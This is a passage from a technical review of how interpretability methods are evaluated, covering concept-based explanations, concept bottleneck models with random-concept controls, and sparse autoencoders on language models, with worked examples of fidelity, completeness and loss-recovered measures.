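output error ≤ L × reconstruction error
```

where *L* is the most that the later layers can amplify a change in the activations. In the zebra example, *L* for the zebra score is √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3, and the averaged residual has length 0.71. The score could therefore change by at most 2.3, and it changed by 1. On ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found that the actual output error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final linear classifier and a tenth of it before the averaging step. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the head is insensitive. A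 tiny reconstruction error does guarantee similar outputs, but at ordinary sizes the limit is too loose to show which of two methods preserves them better.

FACE's closer match to the outputs doesn't establish that it found the concepts the network uses. For the CelebA class "Gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, ICE the forehead and FACE facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues infer that the network relies on facial features. In a more direct test, which deletes the most important concepts, FACE scored 0.635 on CelebA, far above ICE's 0.365 but close to CRAFT's 0.604 (standard deviation 0.036). Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people can interpret FACE's concepts.

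### A decision tree on the concept scores

ICE's linear classifier shows how much each concept adds to a score but not how concepts combine. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, replaced it with a decision tree that splits images by whether they are similar to each concept. They tested both classifiers on groups of 4 to 14 bird species from CUB with 5 to 30 concepts, and averaged the results.

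| Model | Accuracy on true labels | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 97.75% | – |
| ICE's linear classifier | 88.50% | 88.93% |
| Decision tree | 78.67% | 78.71% |

The linear classifier is a frozen head because it uses the network's own weights. The tree is a retrained head, and its row covers two sets of trees. Mutahar and Miller trained one set on the true labels to measure accuracy and the other on the network's predictions to measure agreement.

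The two columns are almost equal because the network is almost always right on such small groups of species. It is wrong on 2.25% of images, so the linear classifier's accuracy and its agreement with the network can't differ by more than 2.25 points. The agreement is also only about 2 points above the level that independent errors would produce. A harder task, on which the network made more mistakes, would have tested fidelity better.

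Both models improved little beyond 15 concepts. With only five concepts, the linear classifier's lowest scores were 20% or less, while the tree's stayed above 50%. A likely reason is that the tree is a retrained head and can adapt to whatever information the concept scores still contain, so its better result is weak evidence about the network. In a separate study with human participants, Mutahar and Miller found the trees more interpretable than the linear explanations.

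### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a set of concepts contains enough information to recover the network's accuracy. Their completeness score is

```
              accuracy through the concepts − chance
completeness = ──────────────────────────────────────
                   network's accuracy − chance
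```

where chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they match the network's accuracy.

Subtracting chance accuracy matters when concepts are useful only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs whether an odd number of *m* features are present, where each feature is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess. Those *m* − 1 concepts have a completeness of 0, though their raw accuracy is 50%, and adding the last one raises the score to 1.

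The completeness score rescales the accuracy gap by an amount that depends on the number of classes. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. That corresponds to an accuracy of 88.8%, a gap of 1.2 points, but predictions made through the concepts could match the network's on anywhere from 78.8% to 98.8% of reviews. A completeness of 0.90 would mean a gap of 4 points on the reviews, but 8.8 points on the paper's data set of 50 animal classes, where the network is also 90% accurate and chance is about 2%.

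The method first scores each part of the input by how closely its activations align with each concept direction, and sets low scores to zero. Yeh and colleagues then train a small neural network *g*, with 500 hidden units, to turn the concept scores into activations for the frozen head. They train *g* so that the head's output predicts the true labels. In their own discovery method, they also train the concept directions for this purpose.

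The completeness score is computed with the network's head frozen so that it depends on the network's own parameters, but this may constrain the result very little. The map from concepts to activations could compute the class itself, then output activations that the head classifies correctly. Concepts that the network does not use might therefore still score close to 1. This makes completeness closer to a test with a retrained head, which is the explicit design of concept bottlenecks (models that predict from concepts named in advance).

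Yeh and colleagues also tested the review network by adding five phrases typical of a concept to the end of reviews. The average score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 before the change. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from the most negative concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from the most positive. The network therefore responds to such phrases, as any competent review classifier would.

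Kůr and colleagues define completeness differently, as how well the best possible head could recover the network's outputs, rather than the true labels, from the concept scores, so it measures output fidelity. They fitted new heads to concepts from five methods, including NMF and a sparse autoencoder, and reduced the output error by at most about 9% compared with the frozen head. This small gain suggests that most of the error came from information missing from the concept scores. Retraining helped much more in Mutahar and Miller's five-concept bird test, but the results don't conflict, because that test counted only top labels, while Kůr and colleagues measured errors across all 1,000 class scores.

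## Concept bottlenecks with a retrained final classifier

In a concept bottleneck, researchers choose named concepts such as "striped" or "yellow belly" in advance, whereas ICE leaves the viewer to name its concepts. The model gives an image a score for each concept, and a simple classifier predicts the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained whole networks this way, which required someone to annotate the training images with every concept. Later methods add a bottleneck to an existing network and replace its head with a new classifier trained on the true labels. Their accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the original network than it would be if the head were kept frozen.

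### Building a post-hoc bottleneck

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the basic method:

1. They remove the network's head and freeze the remaining layers, called the backbone, which turn an image *x* into activations *f*(*x*).
2. For each concept *i*, they look for a direction *c*ᵢ among the activations. One way is to take 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, fit a linear boundary between the two groups, and use the direction perpendicular to that boundary. These images can come from a different data set. If the backbone belongs to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, CLIP can also turn the word "stripes" directly into a direction.
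3. The concept score measures how far the activations extend in that direction: (*f*(*x*) · *c*ᵢ) / ‖*c*ᵢ‖². Together, these scores make up the concept projection.
4. They train a new linear classifier on the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. A reader then has only a few concepts to inspect for each class.

The results below are accuracy for the CIFAR data sets (small photographs of objects) and CUB (bird species), mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, and area under the ROC curve for the skin-lesion data sets HAM10000 and ISIC. All are multiplied by 100, so random guessing gives an area under the ROC curve of 50.

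| Data set | Original | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

The bottleneck loses 11.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ISIC, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in describing it as comparable to the original model on every data set except CIFAR-100. Using concepts from CLIP's text encoder narrowed the gaps on the CIFAR data sets, raising accuracy to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100.

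In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to build a concept bottleneck on any backbone without concept labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to list features of each class, which served as the concepts, and CLIP to score how well each training image matched each concept. They then trained a projection from the backbone's activations to reproduce the pattern of CLIP's scores, and dropped the concepts for which the fit was poor. The final classifier used 25 to 35 concepts per class. For comparison, they trained an equally sparse classifier directly on the original activations.

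| Data set | Original | Sparse classifier on activations | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

The bottleneck is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the original network. On three of the five data sets, it is more accurate than the same kind of head applied to the original activations, probably because each concept score combines many activations, so 30 scores can draw on more information than 30 single activations. The scores can have this advantage even if they don't measure the concepts they are named after.

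The two papers report accuracies of 61.2% and 76.7% for the original CUB network, although both took a ResNet-18 from the same public collection. In both papers, the bottleneck is 2.4 points less accurate than the original network. By the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 images, the bottleneck could agree with the network on 20.0% to 97.6% of bird images in the first paper and 51.0% to 97.6% in the second.

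### The hybrid's residual path

The hybrid version adds a second path around the concepts:

```
class scores = g(concept scores) + r(activations)
```

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the concept classifier *g* and freeze it. They then train *r*, another linear classifier, to correct *g*'s errors. With *r* added, every result in their table is within about 2 points of the original model's.

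The hybrid's accuracy is not evidence about the concepts, because the hybrid could reproduce the original predictions exactly with any set of concepts, including meaningless ones. The projection and *g* are both linear, so *r* can subtract *g*'s contribution and add the original linear head.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that *r* changed labels mainly where the bottleneck was unsure and likely to be wrong. But on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.0%, so *r* must have changed the label of at least 16% of the images. For those images, the listed concepts alone would give a different label from the model's. The displayed concept weights are the same with or without *r*, so they don't show this disagreement. Oikarinen and colleagues left hybrids out of their comparison because they considered the residual path uninterpretable.

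The residual path also makes the hybrid model harder to correct. In one experiment, the training photographs of a class always contained an unrelated object, such as a dog beside every table, and the test photographs did not. Removing the unrelated object's concept from the class and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points across ten such cases for the plain bottleneck, but by only 5.8 for the hybrid. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the object that remained in the residual path.

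### How random concepts can carry the answer

Without a residual path, the classifier has only the concept scores to work with, but it can predict well even when those scores are meaningless. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by replacing the concept directions with random ones and constructing a classifier that recovers the network's answers from the resulting scores.

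Suppose the network's activation vectors have *d* entries but lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, with *m* less than *d*. Each activation vector *a* can then be written as *Uz*, where *U* is a fixed matrix and *z* is a vector of *m* numbers. A random matrix *P* produces *K* concept scores, and *W* is the network's linear head.

```
Random concept scores:    c = Pa = (PU)z
Recover z:                z = (PU)⁺c
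Recover the activations:  a = Uz = U(PU)⁺c
Apply the original head:  Wa = WU(PU)⁺c
```

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by *PU* exactly, with probability 1, when there are at least *m* random scores. The last line multiplies the scores by fixed weights, so a linear classifier on random concepts can give exactly the network's class scores. The paper's version also covers scores passed through an invertible function such as tanh, but the classifier must then undo that function first.

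The zebra network from the ICE example shows this with numbers. Its head computes the zebra score as 3*a* + *b* + *c* and the horse score as *a* + 4*b* + *c*. Suppose that *c* always equals *a*, so the three activations vary in only two ways, and take two arbitrary combinations as concept scores:

```
s₁ = 2a − b − c
s₂ = −a + b + 2c

zebra = 1.5s₁ + 2.5s₂
horse =   −s₁ +   3s₂
```

For activations of (2, 1, 2), *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₂ is 3, which gives a zebra score of 9 and a horse score of 8, the same as the network's. If someone named *s*₁ "striped" and *s*₂ "has a mane", the weights would look like a sensible explanation, because stripes would count towards a zebra and against a horse, and a mane would count towards both.

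An earlier theorem covers cases with too few random concepts for exact recovery. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that a linear classifier on *k* random concepts can approximate any linear classifier on the *d* activations with an expected squared error of at most

```
λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²
```

where *w* is the original classifier's weights and λ_max is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The limit falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at *k* = *d*. Schmalwasser and colleagues' construction needs only *m* concepts, which may be far fewer. They extend the argument to activations on a curved surface, using a theorem by which the number of random scores needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of *d*. Recovering the answers from a curved surface may take a more flexible classifier than the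 usual linear one.

These results establish that a suitable classifier exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training with a penalty that favours using few concepts would find one.

### Random against named concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-100 with CLIP's frozen image encoder as the backbone. They used fixed random directions as concepts and trained only the final linear classifier. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. A separate decoder also reconstructed the original activations from the concept scores with less and less error, as the theory predicts.

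They then compared these random bottlenecks with post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks, whose named concepts came from an annotated image collection, a knowledge graph or GPT-3. With the same number of concepts, the named ones were only marginally more accurate, and the pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic data set. The meaning of the concepts is therefore not needed to explain most of such a bottleneck's accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass their concepts entirely. It used random strings and terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law as controls.

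Random concepts do much worse when the classifier can use only a few of them for each class. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing bottlenecks at a fixed average number of non-zero weights per class, and the table shows accuracy when that average is five. Their own method, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects described in words.

| Data set and backbone | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
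|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

On CIFAR-100 the random concepts fall 36 points behind VLG-CBM, but the limit doesn't always put them behind. With a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, random concepts beat the label-free ones by 15 points. This may be because that backbone had already learned to separate the bird species, so almost any directions were good enough.

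A limit of five also makes the explanation more complete, because papers often show only a class's top few concepts even when the classifier uses many more. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each CUB class, 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions changed, compared with 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. An explanation that shows only five of the label-free model's concepts per class therefore omits concepts that affect about half of its predictions.

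### A fixed rule on synthetic images

Even if a bottleneck beats random concepts, its score named "striped" may not respond to stripes. Testing this requires images whose true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic data set in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The backbone was trained on images with several objects, and the bottleneck had to classify images with one.

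Two classifiers received the same concept scores. One was the usual trained classifier, and the other was a fixed rule that assigns the correct class whenever the concepts are correct. A trained classifier can adapt to scores that don't match their names, but the fixed rule relies on each score measuring the concept it is named after. Guessing would be right 1 time in 36, or about 3%.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
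|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, out-of-domain images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors, task images | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, task images | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, task images | 58% | 100% | 78% |
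| Grounding DINO, task images | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is 99% to 100% accurate in every row, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish good concepts from bad. The fixed rule's accuracy ranges from perfect to barely above chance. The out-of-domain images were abstract patterns and similar pictures that shared the concept's name but looked very different from the task's images. The projection learned from them recognised the concepts in 98% of cases on images of the same kind, so the usual check on held-out concept data would not have revealed the problem either.

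Concept accuracy is also an unreliable guide here, even though it measures the concepts directly. Grounding DINO's concepts are 85% accurate, but the fixed rule almost never works with them.

Four of the other seven sources had concept accuracy below 85%, but all four did better under the fixed rule. The 85% may be high partly because most concepts are absent from any given image. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there must be at least ten concepts, and each image has three, so a score that never detected anything would be right at least 70% of the time. The source in the second row had only 70% concept accuracy but 99% accuracy under the fixed rule. Its concept directions were almost identical to the correct ones, so its scores probably ranked the concepts correctly but had misplaced cut-offs.

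The fixed rule requires concepts that define each class exactly, and few real data sets have them. When a data set has concept annotations, researchers can approximate the rule by training the final classifier on the true concepts and then applying it, unchanged, to the predicted ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues compare their rule to this strategy, which comes from the original work on concept bottlenecks.

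### Shifted concept data and systematic label errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is that the images used to learn a concept differ from the task's images, even though the concept means the same thing in both. They adapt a result from the theory of learning across data sets:

```
concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the concept data
                            + ½ × divergence between the data sets
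                            + sampling term + shared-rule term
```

The last term, which they assume is negligible, is the error of the best single projection for both data sets. To estimate the divergence, they train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images by their activations and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. The estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it is always right (ε = 0).

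The correlation between this estimate and the actual loss of concept accuracy between data sets was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on CUB, where the concepts came from an annotated image collection called Broden. The estimate requires no concept labels for the task, so researchers can use it in the setting post-hoc bottlenecks were designed for.

The second cause is systematic error in labels that another model generates. At the point where training on those labels ends, the slope of the true concept error is proportional to

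```
average of (generated label − true label) × activations
```

If this average is zero, training on the true labels would have led to the same projection. The average is zero when the labels are correct or when their errors are unrelated to the activations. A model that labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water makes errors that correlate with the activations for water, and the projection learns them. Random errors tend to cancel out. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, 75% of images with stripes still have the label "striped", compared with 25% of other images, so the projection can learn the difference.

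The result for random errors may not carry over to harder data. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate noise in concept annotations reduced both accuracy and interpretability, and that a susceptible subset of concepts accounted for most of the lost performance. Elements has simple, clearly distinct concepts, so errors average out more easily.

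Schmalwasser and colleagues measure systematic error by the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations, both of which require true concept labels. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with activations on both Elements and CUB, while errors from randomly flipped labels did not.

The correlation is less useful for choosing between labelling models. Its average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which led Schmalwasser and colleagues to prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. Yet the fixed rule reached only 4% with Grounding DINO's labels, against 54% and 78% with the others. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting other concepts, and an average correlation doesn't capture how much those failures hurt the rule's performance.

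### Leakage and wrong concepts

Many papers discuss the weakness of accuracy as a problem of leakage, in which concept scores carry extra information about the label and the classifier uses it. A "striped" score could be high for every striped animal but slightly higher for zebras than for tigers. The score would match its name, but the classifier could use the small difference to tell the two species apart. A wrong concept is a different fault, in which the score doesn't track what its name describes.

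Schmalwasser and colleagues show that concept errors and leakage can each occur without the other. When they learned the concepts from the task's own images, concept error was zero, but the trained classifier scored 0.56 on a standard leakage measure. With out-of-domain images, the concepts were much worse, but the leakage score fell to 0.41. The fixed rule has zero leakage by definition, even when the concepts it receives are wrong, so a low leakage score does not ensure that the concept names are right.

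Leakage affects how to read a small accuracy gap. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, report that bottlenecks with concepts chosen in advance often trail the original network significantly once researchers control for leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that the evidence of harm to interpretability is often inconclusive, and that eliminating leakage would make the models impractical under common real-world constraints. This is a reasonable case for tolerating leakage in a model meant for use, but it doesn't justify inferring from the model's accuracy that the named concepts are sufficient for the task.

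### Accuracy as a sign of usefulness

Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat accuracy only as evidence that a bottleneck is useful. They argue that people are less likely to adopt a readable model that performs worse, and they caution that concept weights may not reflect causal effects. Other researchers have inferred more from accuracy. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the conventional intuition is that good accuracy indicates useful semantic information in the concept layer.

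Accuracy alone is not enough to show even that a post-hoc bottleneck is useful. Anyone who builds one already has the original network, which usually predicts better. The bottleneck adds named concepts, which are useful only if people can rely on the names, for example to find and remove a mistake.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with 30 volunteers on nine classification tasks. In each task, one class had a misleading association in the training images. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for that class and deleted those that seemed irrelevant. Accuracy on the class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. This is better evidence that the concept names are meaningful than the accuracy tables are, because volunteers choosing by meaningless names should have done no better than random deletion.

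*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso et al., 2024) largely confirmed that the bottlenecks preserve accuracy, but did not replicate the finding that people can improve them by editing. In its user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% when people chose which concepts to delete, and to 74.1% when the choice was random. Even deletions chosen for their effect on accuracy lowered it to 74.7%, so participants may have had little to gain in that setup. The claim of usefulness therefore rests mainly on accuracy, which random concepts can also achieve, though the failed replication doesn't prove that the concept names were wrong.

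## Language models run through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features from a language model's activations, unlike a concept bottleneck. Researchers usually test SAEs with a frozen head, but the usual scores for this test can look excellent even when the model has become much worse.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each block of a language model reads and then adds to. An SAE processes one such list, *x*, in three steps:

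1. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as *x* has entries.
2. A sparsity rule sets all but a few of the scores to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction, *x̂*.

```
Scores:          z = sparsify(W_enc (x − b))
Reconstruction:  x̂ = W_dec z + b
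Training loss:   ‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty
```

Early SAEs set negative scores to zero and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores, which also shrank the scores that remained. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead used a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest scores and needs no penalty. A third rule, JumpReLU, keeps every score above a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

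Suppose an SAE has three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4.5). If the encoder measures how far the activation extends in each direction, the scores are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the third feature, so the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.24, 4.32).

With this SAE spliced in, the model's later layers receive (3.24, 4.32) instead of (3, 4.5). The usual SAE training loss does not measure how this changes the model's predictions.

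An SAE can have low reconstruction error and still not be useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, though such a dictionary would have no structure to interpret.

### Explained variance, change in loss and KL divergence

A language model's loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The common measures for SAEs are as follows, where each is an average over many tokens, *x̄* is the average activation, and *p* and *q* in the KL divergence are the probabilities from the original and spliced models:

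```
FVU                = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²
Explained variance = 1 − FVU
Change in loss     = loss(spliced) − loss(original)
KL divergence      = Σ p log(p / q), summed over possible next tokens
Loss recovered     = (loss(deleted) − loss(spliced)) / (loss(deleted) − loss(original))
```

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Some papers define explained variance differently. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error by E‖*x*‖² without subtracting the average, so an SAE that always guessed the average would score above zero.

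As with factorised concepts, a good reconstruction doesn't ensure good predictions. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of the language model Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Explained variance was high in almost every layer. The spliced model's loss was close to the original's in the first two layers, much higher in the next three, and gradually lower after that. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally brought the loss closer to the original's.

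Unlike KL divergence, the change in loss depends on which token actually came next. Suppose the original model gives "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the spliced model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Splicing raises the loss from 0.74 to 1 bit if the next word is "cat", but lowers it from 1.74 to 1.32 bits if the next word is "dog". The KL divergence is 0.03 bits in both cases, because it depends only on the two models' probabilities.

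If words followed with the original model's probabilities, the average change in loss would equal the KL divergence, which here is 0.6 × 0.26 − 0.3 × 0.42, or 0.03 bits. This holds for any pair of distributions. A small increase in loss is therefore good evidence of output fidelity when the original model's probabilities are accurate, but where they are inaccurate, the SAE can change them without raising the loss.

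### Loss recovered and its baseline

A loss increase of 0.1 nats is hard to judge by itself, so many papers report loss recovered. A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction doesn't change the average loss, 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than deleting the activation, and a negative score means that it is worse. The score therefore depends on how much deletion raises the loss.

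Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over the data. Zeroing the residual stream usually does far more damage because later layers never receive such an input in normal use. Suppose the original model's loss is 3.0 nats and rises to 3.4 with the SAE spliced in. If zero ablation raises the loss to 13 nats, loss recovered is (13 − 3.4)/(13 − 3.0), or 96%. If mean ablation raises it to 8 nats, loss recovered is (8 − 3.4)/(8 − 3.0), or 92%, so the apparent shortfall doubles from 4% to 8% even though the SAE's outputs are identical.

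Researchers have objected that a far weaker model would also score well on this measure, guessing that GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the losses of several Pythia models on the same text, which lets us check a similar case. The last column below treats each row as an attempted reconstruction of Pythia-6.9B, and assumes that deletion gives the same loss as guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens (10.82 nats).

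| Model | Loss (nats) | "Loss recovered" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 80% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 87% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B through an SAE | 3.205 | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 100% |

Pythia-70M has about 1% of the large model's parameters but "recovers" 80% of its loss. If deletion made the model confidently wrong, which is worse than guessing uniformly, every percentage below 100% would be even higher.

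*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still uses the zero baseline. It reports that a compressed SAE for Qwen2.5-3B, with 293 times fewer learned decoder values, retains 84% of the loss recovered by a full-sized one. That figure may hide a large drop in performance. If zero ablation added 8 nats to the model's loss and the full-sized SAE recovered nearly all of them, the missing 16% would be about 1.2 nats, compared with a difference of 1.6 nats between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B.

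The baseline matters less for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations, because they all have the same deletion loss and changing it can't change their order. It matters when a paper presents the percentage as the share of the model that the SAE has captured.

### The compute-equivalent measure

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed estimating how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as the spliced model. Researchers train models of increasing size in the same way, fit a curve of loss against training compute, and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the spliced model's loss.

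They applied the measure to an SAE with 16 million features, trained on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. With the SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. By the zero-ablation measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) gave the less favorable figure, roughly ten times less compute.

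Both figures describe the same increase in loss. They differ because early training removes most of a model's loss, and each further small reduction takes a large amount of compute. The 10% figure therefore indicates that removing the remaining 1.8% of the loss takes about nine-tenths of the training compute, not that the SAE's features hold a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge.

Pythia models showed the same pattern in 2026. With an SAE spliced into its middle layer, Pythia-6.9B had a slightly higher loss than Pythia-1.4B. Pythia's developers trained both models on the same amount of text, so the smaller one took about a fifth of the compute to train. The SAE was small, and a larger one would probably do better. It had 16,384 features and was trained on 5 million activations, while GPT-4's had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

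The compute-equivalent measure requires a family of smaller models and a precise curve, which take a lot of compute to produce. It also can't fairly compare SAEs placed in different parts of a network. Splicing an SAE into one attention layer's output usually does little harm because the residual stream carries most of the information past that layer, while an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct all the information the stream carries.

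### Recent increases in loss

Newer papers more often report the increase in loss directly. Delisle and Tan spliced SAEs with 64 active features into the middle layers of nine open models, which raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. These models are small, and each figure is for splicing an SAE into a single layer.

Part of the increase in a language model's loss from splicing in an SAE is easy to remove. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the usual way, then added the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs to the training loss for only the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase by 20% to 50%. Two other light adjustments, one of them a linear map, gave similar improvements, but the improvements didn't add up when the methods were combined. Karvonen infers that they all correct the same error.

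Brief fine-tuning improved the loss but didn't reliably improve the features. On SAEBench, a set of tests that include checking whether SAE features match known concepts, some scores rose and others fell. The fine-tuning had mainly adapted the dictionary's output to the later layers, so a researcher who saw only the smaller gap might wrongly conclude that the dictionary had captured more of the model.

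### Massive activations inflate explained variance

Explained variance can be misleading because variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme values can account for nearly all of it. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a passage, have enormous values in a few entries of the residual stream. These massive activations draw attention from other tokens and may carry little information about the text.

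Delisle and Tan measured this using the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which the activations vary most. If PC1 accounts for a share *w* of the variance, then

```
total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)
```

An SAE can easily reconstruct one dominant direction, so the first term is nearly zero. The total FVU then understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − *w*). In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance. The SAE fails to explain 33% of the remaining 0.112%, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance, so its explained variance is 99.96%.

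| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained variance | Explained outside PC1 | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 79.2% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

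The Qwen SAE has the highest explained variance in the table, and the Gemma-2-9B SAE has the lowest. But the Qwen SAE has the lowest explained variance outside PC1, and splicing it in causes a larger loss than splicing in the Gemma-2-9B SAE, although losses from different models are only roughly comparable.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the PC1 part back after reconstruction. For Qwen, this reduced the increase in loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats and the error outside PC1 by a third. On the few tokens with massive activations, the standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild PC1. In the other eight models, the remedy lowered the increase in loss by 11% or less.

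The effect on published scores depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length, which largely removes the problem. For their GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the first principal component was 1.03 times the total FVU on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times on the original ones. For a public set of Qwen SAEs, the median ratio was 98.8. In the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested, removing the most extreme 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

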